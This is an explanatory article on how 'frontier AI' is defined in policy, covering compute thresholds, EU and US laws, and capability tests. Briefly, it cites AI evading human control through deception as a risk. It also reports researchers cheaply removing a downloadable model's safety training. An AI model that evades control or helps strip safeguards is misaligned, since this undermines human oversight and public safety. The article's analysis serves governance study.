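# How the boundaries of frontier AI are drawn and contested

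## What "frontier AI" means and how the term entered policy

Governments, companies and researchers use "frontier AI" to mean the most advanced general-purpose AI of the day, which in practice means the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023 the term has also been a regulatory category. A developer whose model falls inside it may have to test the model for dangerous abilities, report on it to a government or open it to outside auditors. These duties don't apply to a model just outside the category, even if users could hardly tell it apart from one inside.

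The definition therefore matters, and there are several. In November 2026, *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) still found no single agreed one. The paper lists definitions based on how a model compares with its rivals, whether it could do serious harm, or how much computation went into it. It also includes critics who call the term hype.

### Models, compute and proxies

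Most definitions of frontier AI start from the concept of a foundation model. Researchers at Stanford University coined that term in 2021 for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The typical example is a large language model, which learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. The roughly equivalent term in EU law is "general-purpose AI model". Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one task or a few. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins.

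Training such a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical settings to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. (FLOPS usually means operations per second, a measure of speed.) The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023) says training compute grew by a factor of 55 million over the preceding decade. Legislators and officials have set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 or 26 zeros.

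A compute threshold uses an easily measured quantity as a proxy for what the rule is meant to address. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. It warns that definitions that stack proxies in this way can easily become disconnected from their purpose.

A proxy can be over-inclusive, covering systems that do not pose the risk, or under-inclusive, missing systems that do. A compute threshold might cover an enormous model that only composes music but miss a small model trained to design toxins. A tolerable proxy can also become a bad one over time. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of the field's terminology, gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which at first defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical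 operations per second. As chips got faster, the government had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from the country's adversaries.

Drawing a boundary around frontier AI involves more than choosing a proxy. It requires deciding what unit the boundary covers, what test places a unit inside it, and what duty follows.

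The boundary of frontier AI can be drawn around a model, a whole system, a developer or a use. Programmers can turn a finished model into a more capable system by adding software that lets it plan, browse the web and act step by step. The UK government's discussion paper noted that such improvements need little computation, so many people could make them cheaply. A rule based only on the computation used to train the model does not account for them. The EU's AI Act covers both systems and models. It prohibits systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, whatever the underlying model, and has a separate category for general-purpose models "with systemic risk".

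The test can be a number, a score on an evaluation or an official's judgement. The duty can be anything from filing a form to waiting for a licence, and the heavier it is, the less error in the test is acceptable. Wrongly including fifty harmless models does little damage if their developers each owe the government a short notice, but serious damage if each needs a licence. Some disagreements about where a threshold should sit are really about what happens to the developers above it.

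### From a white paper to Bletchley Park

AI researchers already used the word "frontier" loosely when OpenAI released the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* on 6 July 2023. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and a law firm, as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that might have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety" (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). Its examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

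The definition uses the word "could" because Anderljung and colleagues wanted duties to apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. They did not think that any model then in use had reached the level of danger that concerned them, but they thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation might. So when the category entered policy, it mostly covered models that nobody had yet built. It also excluded narrow models, including dangerous ones. They reasoned that someone who trains a model to find the most toxic compounds can foresee the harm, and that more targeted law can deal with it.

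"Frontier AI Regulation" acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for a statute. Its appendix says a legal definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Developers should also be able to tell before training whether a planned model will count. Because no rigorous method existed for predicting whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities, the paper presents a compute threshold as one option among several and describes its drawbacks. It says any definition is likely to be over-inclusive and calls for broad, clear exemptions to compensate. Some authors disagreed with the basic idea and preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, dangerous or not.

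Twenty days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted something close to that minority view when they launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) defines frontier models as large-scale models whose abilities go beyond those "currently present in the most advanced existing models" and which can handle many kinds of task. The definition does not mention danger. Read literally, it also excludes every model that already exists, since a model cannot surpass itself, yet the Forum opened membership to organisations that "develop and deploy" frontier models. The founders presumably meant models that were ahead of the field when they were built. The Forum has since changed its definition. On launch day Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the new body a trade organisation and perhaps the first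 true AI lobby.

The British government adopted the term next. On 7 September 2023 it renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It had set up the taskforce earlier that year with an initial £100 million, under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Ministers said in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) that the new name acknowledged the taskforce's role in evaluating risk at the frontier, and systems that could threaten public safety and global security. On the day of the change, UKTN (2023) reported the danger-based definition, almost word for word from the July white paper.

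Less than three weeks later, the same government was using a different definition. On 26 September, the UK government published the scope of its upcoming international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Safety Summit* (2023) described frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The summit would concentrate on misuse, such as in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. It would leave misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international processes and to national governments. Critics soon asked for a wider scope, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported.

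The treatment of narrow systems changed during these weeks. The scope document acknowledged that a few might be dangerous enough to discuss. The October discussion paper then named the models underlying ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard as frontier AI, and excluded AlphaFold, the Go-playing AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3 because they could perform a narrower range of tasks. A week later, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) placed at the frontier both general-purpose models and "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the declaration. The summit chair's statement described the result as an initial mutual understanding.

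### Most advanced, or dangerous enough?

By the end of 2023, "frontier" had two meanings, and official documents used both with little comment on the difference. A model could be at the frontier because it was among the best in existence, or because of the harm it might do to people. Toner and Fist distinguished the two meanings that autumn in *Regulating the AI Frontier*, after a series of workshops with participants from industry, universities and civil society. (Fist had also co-written the July white paper.) Toner and Fist observed that only the first, relative meaning fits the ordinary sense of the word, and they divided it into a "thin" frontier of unprecedented models and a "thicker" one that includes systems somewhat behind the leaders.

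The relative and danger-based definitions of frontier AI can classify the same model differently. Suppose a model is the first able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and two years later twenty better models are on sale. The old model no longer counts as frontier AI under the relative definition, but it and the twenty newer models all count under the danger-based one, because the virus is still just as deadly. If anything, the old model is more worrying by then, because more people can get it. As the field advances, the danger-based category tends to grow while the relative one stays small.

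Defining frontier AI by danger does not produce a fixed class either. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a model might stop qualifying as society's defences improve, and that better algorithms would meanwhile let developers reach the dangerous level with less computation. The boundary therefore moves when the balance between attack and defence shifts, whereas a definition based on the most advanced models moves when a competitor releases a better one.

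Each reading has a practical drawback. The danger reading ties the duty to the reason for having it, but it is nearly circular in practice, because a regulator must judge a model's danger to decide whether anyone has to assess that danger. The relative reading avoids this problem, and Toner and Fist thought it the more feasible basis for regulation, largely because they wanted rules that would give governments visibility into models whose abilities nobody could yet predict. But it stops covering a dangerous model once the leading models have surpassed it. The British definition is also ambiguous about what "today" means. If it means October 2023, every later model as good as GPT-4 will always count as frontier AI. If it means the day on which someone applies the test, GPT-4 left the category long ago.

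Combining the two definitions does not help much. In its recommendations for the summit, the Gradient Institute described frontier models as ones that match or exceed the most advanced models and could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks. Read strictly, this covers only models that meet both conditions, so it again excludes the ageing virus-making model in the example. The problem probably seemed academic in 2023, because the few models that might soon become dangerous were also the newest and best, so either definition covered nearly the same models.

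### Rival names

"Frontier AI" has always been one of many terms for advanced AI systems. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* counts 101 definitions across 69 such terms. Anderljung and colleagues avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU's draft law already used it and they wanted a narrower class. "Foundation model" describes how a model is made and how widely people can apply it, but doesn't suggest that it is especially powerful. "Advanced AI" suggests power without indicating how much.

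The US government has used several terms in quick succession. President Biden's October 2023 order used "dual-use foundation models", and President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump signed an order with "Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The order asks agencies to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It also created a category called "covered frontier models".

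On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order did not include a legal definition, which the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). In early December, some agencies were still writing "AI", although Trump had called people who avoid the new term "the enemy" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

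The renaming does not help separate frontier AI from other AI, since the new term covers a spam filter as well as the strongest model in existence. It may also cause problems, because AI developers typically reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and so past the frontier, while federal documents now apply it to all AI. Courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cautions may differ from what experts mean. A statute that used the new term without defining it would risk being read differently from how experts understand it.

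In a 1983 article in the *American Sociological Review*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary work" for the effort people put into describing what is and isn't science in order to win authority or resources. One of his examples was John Tyndall, a physicist and public lecturer in Victorian London. Against clergymen, Tyndall presented science as practical and tested by experiment, unlike religion. Against engineers and mechanics, who could claim much of the credit for industrial progress, he presented it as theoretical and pursued for its own sake. In Gieryn's account, science really has both sides, and Tyndall chose which to present according to his opponent. The history of "frontier AI" includes similar boundary work. The Forum's definition of a frontier model was also its condition of membership, and Britain's choice of the frontier as its subject helped to decide which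 harms ministers would discuss at Bletchley. Whether those boundaries were also drawn in the right place is a separate question that depends on evidence about the models.

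## Drawing the line by training compute

Most laws that single out frontier AI do so by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Defenders of this method treat compute as a way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, not as a danger in itself. They argue that regulators have to identify these models early and cheaply, and that no other measure lets them do both.

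### The case for counting operations

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) set out the case for drawing the line by training compute, and much of it is about timing. A large training run takes tens of thousands of chips and millions of dollars, so a company works out beforehand how big the model will be and how much data it will process. Those two figures are enough to estimate the compute. The estimate can therefore be used to decide which models are subject to duties that have to start during training, such as guarding the unfinished model against theft. Ability tests and user counts come too late for those duties, because they require a model that has been finished or released.

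Heim and Koessler also thought compute was hard to game. A developer might stay below a benchmark threshold by lowering the model's score without making the model much weaker. But if the training method stays the same, cutting compute makes the model weaker, and so less of a concern for regulators. Outsiders can also, in principle, check how much compute a developer used, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code or data.

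Compute also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and excluding salaries and experiments. Few university groups or start-ups can spend that much on one run, so a threshold at that level spares them without a special exemption. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* centres its defence on this point and calls compute thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation. But the protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. The number of operations per dollar from machine-learning chips had been doubling every 2.1 years, and at that pace the $70 million run would cost $7 million after about seven years.

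A compute threshold makes sense only if training compute is related to danger. Scaling laws provide the first link, since they describe how a model's prediction error falls along a fairly regular curve as training compute rises. Lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler accepted that each of these links is loose. Ability can jump while error falls smoothly, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

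They proposed using compute only as an initial filter to identify which developers must notify the government and examine their models closely. The results of that examination would then determine what safeguards each model needs. A developer might have to take some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, but could drop them if testing showed they were unnecessary. Other fields already use initial filters this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carries out a full risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to study their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of what the platforms do.

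A year later, California's experts endorsed the idea less enthusiastically. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for their advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) agreed that compute figures are available early and that authoritative ways of measuring compute exist. But they advised against using compute alone, and concluded that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as a cheap first screen. Among their reasons were that different kinds of model need very different amounts of compute, that better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed, and that a training figure does not reflect how many people end up relying on a model. They also noted that developers were shifting computation from training to answering questions, which a training threshold does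 not count.

The two papers are closer than their tone suggests, since both would use compute only to start an inquiry, not to settle it. They leave open whether the threshold should rise or fall over time, though Heim and Koessler saw reasons for both. If the threshold is meant to follow the leading models, it has to rise. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would take the leading models from 10^25 to 10^26 in roughly twenty months. If the threshold is meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger, it has to fall as algorithms improve.

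*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) is an expert study for the European Commission that Heim co-authored. It recommends using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, because gains in efficiency make it ever harder to track a fixed level of ability. This ties the threshold to the relative meaning of "frontier" and abandons the danger-based one.

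Outsiders also still have little ability to verify training compute. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU and US schemes relied on developers' own figures, and that no government had independent technical means to check them or find undeclared runs. Bommasani and colleagues pointed to an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and very few complied. Cloud records could allow some verification, but not for a developer that owns its data centres.

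### How to estimate a model's compute

The usual estimate needs only two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numerical settings inside the model. The other is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a short piece of text that averages somewhat less than a word. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about twice as many again. That comes to six operations per parameter per token:

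training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula ignores some smaller calculations, but it is usually precise enough to compare a model's training compute with a threshold set at a round power of ten. Two models from 2024 show how it works, though developers have since released much stronger ones.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The name gives the number of parameters, 405 billion:

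6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of the American 10^26.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only about 37 billion of them. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so only they belong in the formula. The model's training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens:

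6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is therefore a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above the EU threshold. The correct figure is less than a tenth of Llama's, although the two models competed for many of the same users.

A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed and the length of the run, then by the share of that speed they actually reached, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler gave the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, about 53,000 A100s would need a week to perform 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues suggested that a regulator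 could check a developer's honesty by comparing its two estimates, since a false figure would have to fit both the model's design and the chips' running time.

Neither method settles which computation to count. The formula above covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. They argued that the scaling laws described only that stage, and that the later stages usually added about 1% to the total, or about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They also argued that repeating the calculation for every new version would be a heavy burden. The choice makes no difference for the two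 examples, because adding 14% would not move either model across either threshold.

That argument weakened quickly. Only a year later, Erben and colleagues wrote that pre-training compute had become less closely tied to ability, as developers turned to reasoning models, training data written by other models, and methods in which a model learns largely from its own output. They proposed counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. The more compute developers use in later stages, the more a pre-training figure understates the total used to train the model. Legislators have mostly chosen the wider count.

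### Where 10^26 came from

The American figure dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls it the "first living example" of a compute threshold. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company developing such a model had to tell the government about its plans, describe how it was protecting the model from theft, and share the results of its safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

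When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had crossed the threshold. The order's drafters were aiming at the next generation of models, and as late as July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of no model whose developer had officially reported passing it. According to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model to cross it was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order.

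Maldonado argues that the order's 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis. That is right if it is meant to mark the point at which models become dangerous, since nobody had tested a model of that size. But this hardly mattered for the order's own purpose. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a sceptical essay, describes the basic intention as getting OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government about their plans. Any figure somewhat above the models of the day would have done that. The essay accepts a compute threshold for such a temporary need but rejects one for rules that impose real costs. But the threshold remained in use after the order ended. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

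### The American definitions

California adopted the figure in SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. So if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, even though neither stage exceeds the threshold alone.

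The phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning appears to cover both producing attempts at a task, which takes much of the computation, and adjusting parameters. But the definition does not mention the computation that a separate model uses to write training data, or the compute behind the stronger "teacher" model in distillation, so a developer could reasonably leave both out.

SB 53 separately defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Because intention counts, the status can begin when training starts. The same wording seems to exclude a small company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because although the model is over the threshold, the company itself has used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

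New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, now has nearly the same scope as California's SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists two differences: the New York law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities doing academic research. The legislature's original text covered distilled models and required a model to have cost at least $100 million in compute as well as passing the FLOP threshold. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. As a result, a model that passes the FLOP threshold is no longer excluded because its compute cost less than $100 million, and a small model is no longer covered merely because it was distilled from a frontier one.

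Illinois SB 315 matches California's definition, and in August 2026 Maldonado counted three states with such laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would put the same compute threshold into federal law. Like California's law, it counts the original run, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification". The bill defines that phrase elsewhere as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Such changes may require no training, so the phrase doesn't suit a provision that counts training operations. The bill and the state laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers above a certain level of revenue or spending.

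By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development. The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler claimed nearly the same advantages for compute. A capability test might follow the frontier more closely, but it would be hard to apply before training and would probably be complicated.

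### The European scheme

The EU's AI Act works with two compute figures, 10^23 and 10^25, and treats neither as final.

The lower threshold helps to decide whether something is a general-purpose AI model. It does not appear in the Act, which describes models that display "significant generality" and can competently do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concluded that a precise list of such tasks was not feasible. The indicator they use instead is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute, together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. The Commission regards that amount of compute as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large quantity of data. The formula gives a similar figure, 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP, for a billion-parameter model trained on as many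 tokens as Llama 3.1 405B. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) records that an earlier draft suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples of smaller models were non-commercial research projects, which did not represent the models the law was meant to cover.

The guidelines allow for the indicator being wrong in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech meets the indicator because it produces text, but it does not count as general-purpose because transcription is a narrow task. A chess or weather model trained with the same compute does not meet the indicator. An exceptionally versatile model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases.

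The higher figure, 10^25, is in the Act itself. A general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test. The threshold is therefore a proxy for how capable a model is relative to others. An explanatory recital in the Act also counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, a broader measure than in the American laws as worded. Developers of models above the threshold must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. Llama 3.1 405B is over the threshold and DeepSeek-V3 is under it.

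A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs, so they can know this long before the model passes the threshold. Erben and colleagues proposed that the duty to notify begin when a company commits resources to pre-training. The notification may include an argument that the model does not belong in the category, for example because it does not match the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument, but if it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

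The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the results of capability tests and the number of users, with 10,000 registered business users as one sign of wide reach. The Commission could have designated DeepSeek-V3 this way. The American definitions have no equivalent provision for individual models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside them, however capable it proves to be.

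Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Even then, it has to document only what it changed. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. If a company cannot find or estimate the training compute of a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. That is about as much compute as DeepSeek used for the whole of V3. The rule exempts almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, including anyone who finds a way to make it more dangerous with little compute.

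The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, postponing rules for high-risk AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in an October 2026 update, describes the amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The 10^25 presumption was still in place in August, when Maldonado compared it with the American laws. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) had reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. As more models pass 10^25 without matching the leading ones, the scheme depends more on rebuttals, which correct for the old threshold one model at a time.

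Misclassifying a model now also has more serious consequences. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

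## Drawing the line by what a model can do

A capability threshold imposes duties once a model can do a specified thing or performs at a specified level on tests. The rationale is that harm comes from people using a model that can help them do things like make a nerve agent or break into a hospital's computers, rather than from a large training run itself.

### Equal abilities, equal duties

If two models can give an amateur the same help with a weapon, they endanger the same people, so their developers should take the same precautions, even if one model took a hundred times as much computation to train. Maldonado objects that under a compute threshold, models with identical capabilities may fall under different rules. This is partly because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The new model gains much of the stronger one's ability with a fraction of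 the compute.

A compute threshold also rewards developers for finding ways to reach the same dangerous ability with fewer operations, since this lets them avoid the extra duties. Under a capability threshold, they avoid those duties only if the model becomes less able to do harm or appears less able in tests. A capability threshold also places no extra duties on a company that trains an enormous but harmless model.

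The argument for defining frontier AI by capabilities grows stronger with time because, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, such a definition does not depend on a proxy that better algorithms can make obsolete. But capabilities are much harder to measure than compute, and tests of a finished model come too late for duties that start during training, as Heim and Koessler pointed out.

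Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing early versions of a model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Legislators can also write the rule to cover abilities that a developer expects a model to have. Such a rule is timely but depends on the developer's forecast.

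Another choice is whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Alongside its 10^26 threshold, President Biden's 2023 order had a broad definition that covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, or that someone "could easily" modify to do so, even if the developer had added safeguards. This made sense because safeguards can be removed. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model whose parameters anyone could download. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain the relevant knowledge, and once its parameters are public, its developer cannot stop others from removing the refusals.

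### Comparing a model with its rivals

Some capability definitions use a relative test, which compares a model with other models, while others use an absolute test of whether the model can do a specific dangerous task, however well other models do it.

The Frontier Model Forum now uses a relative test. In place of its 2023 wording, it defines a frontier model as one that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose outside audits for developers whose general-purpose AI is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". The EU's "high-impact capabilities" are stricter on paper, since a model must match or exceed the most advanced models, with no year's grace. (In practice, the EU's compute presumption brings in models that might fail this test.)

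The Forum's definition and the auditing paper's usually give the same answer, but they can differ over models that a company keeps secret and uses only internally. Such a model does not raise the Forum's threshold, because it is not in wide use, but it could raise the auditing paper's, depending on whether the state of the art includes models that outsiders have never seen.

In an invented example of a relative test, a developer releases a model in January 2026 and never improves it. The model scores 55 on an index of general ability and can help an amateur make a known weapon. The best widely used model scored 40 in January 2025, and the leading models gain 10 points every six months after that.

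| Date | The model's score | Best score at the time | Best score a year earlier | Passes the Forum's test? | Can still help make the weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 55 | 60 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | 55 | 70 | 50 | Yes | Yes |
| January 2027 | 55 | 80 | 60 | No | Yes |

By January 2027 the model is no longer in the relative class, although it can do everything it could a year earlier. If the leaders had gained 20 points every six months, it would have left by July 2026. How long a developer's duties last therefore depends on how fast its competitors improve. Under a strict reading, the EU's test would never have covered the model, because it was 5 points behind the leader at release.

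The example assumes that everyone agrees on the index. A real rule would need an agreed measure, which might be a set of benchmarks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another option, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before its later training.

A relative test lets a dangerous model leave the class once newer models overtake it. The best argument for this is that a model that beats everything before it may have abilities nobody has yet seen, whereas people have had a year to learn what an older model can do. *Legal Considerations* compares this approach with US chemicals law, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have already made in the country and treats any other substance as new. A relative class also stays fairly small, which suits a programme with few inspectors.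 Brundage and colleagues recommend a basic audit for frontier AI generally and a more thorough one for the companies closest to the state of the art, and they count the shortage of auditors among the most urgent obstacles.

This is a good reason to look closely at new models, but a poor reason to lift safeguards from old ones, because a dangerous model is still dangerous once it is familiar. A relative test also means that some developer will always be regulated, even if no model could hurt anybody, because some model is always the most capable.

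### Naming a dangerous ability

The large AI companies mostly use absolute tests in their own safety policies. Toh and Jain note that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published with them in September, describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company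 sold Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, to the public and let only vetted people and organisations use Mythos, which has looser ones.

This kind of test also applies to models that are not the most capable. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 under the policy even though, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), it did not advance the company's own frontier. Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than its best generally available model. The invented model in the table would reach CB-1 in January 2026 and would still be at CB-1 in January 2027, along with any newer models that could give the same help.

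It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed such a threshold, even when the threshold is plainly worded. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's tests of how far Mythos 5.2 could help experts with demanding scientific work, in one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate how new its ideas were.

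Anthropic decided that those results did not describe a model that can replace a rare expert. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked how much higher the number would have had to be to change that conclusion, and called such assessments "a function of vibes". That is a little unfair, because the evidence was specific and showed a real weakness. But the threshold contains no number, so someone has to decide how to weigh a high score for time saved against a low score for feasibility.

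California's legislators once tried to avoid this problem by tying a relative test to a fixed date. The version of SB 1047 that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Because the comparison was fixed at 2024, a model would stay covered even if its rivals improved. A model that used better algorithms to reach the same performance with less compute would also be covered.

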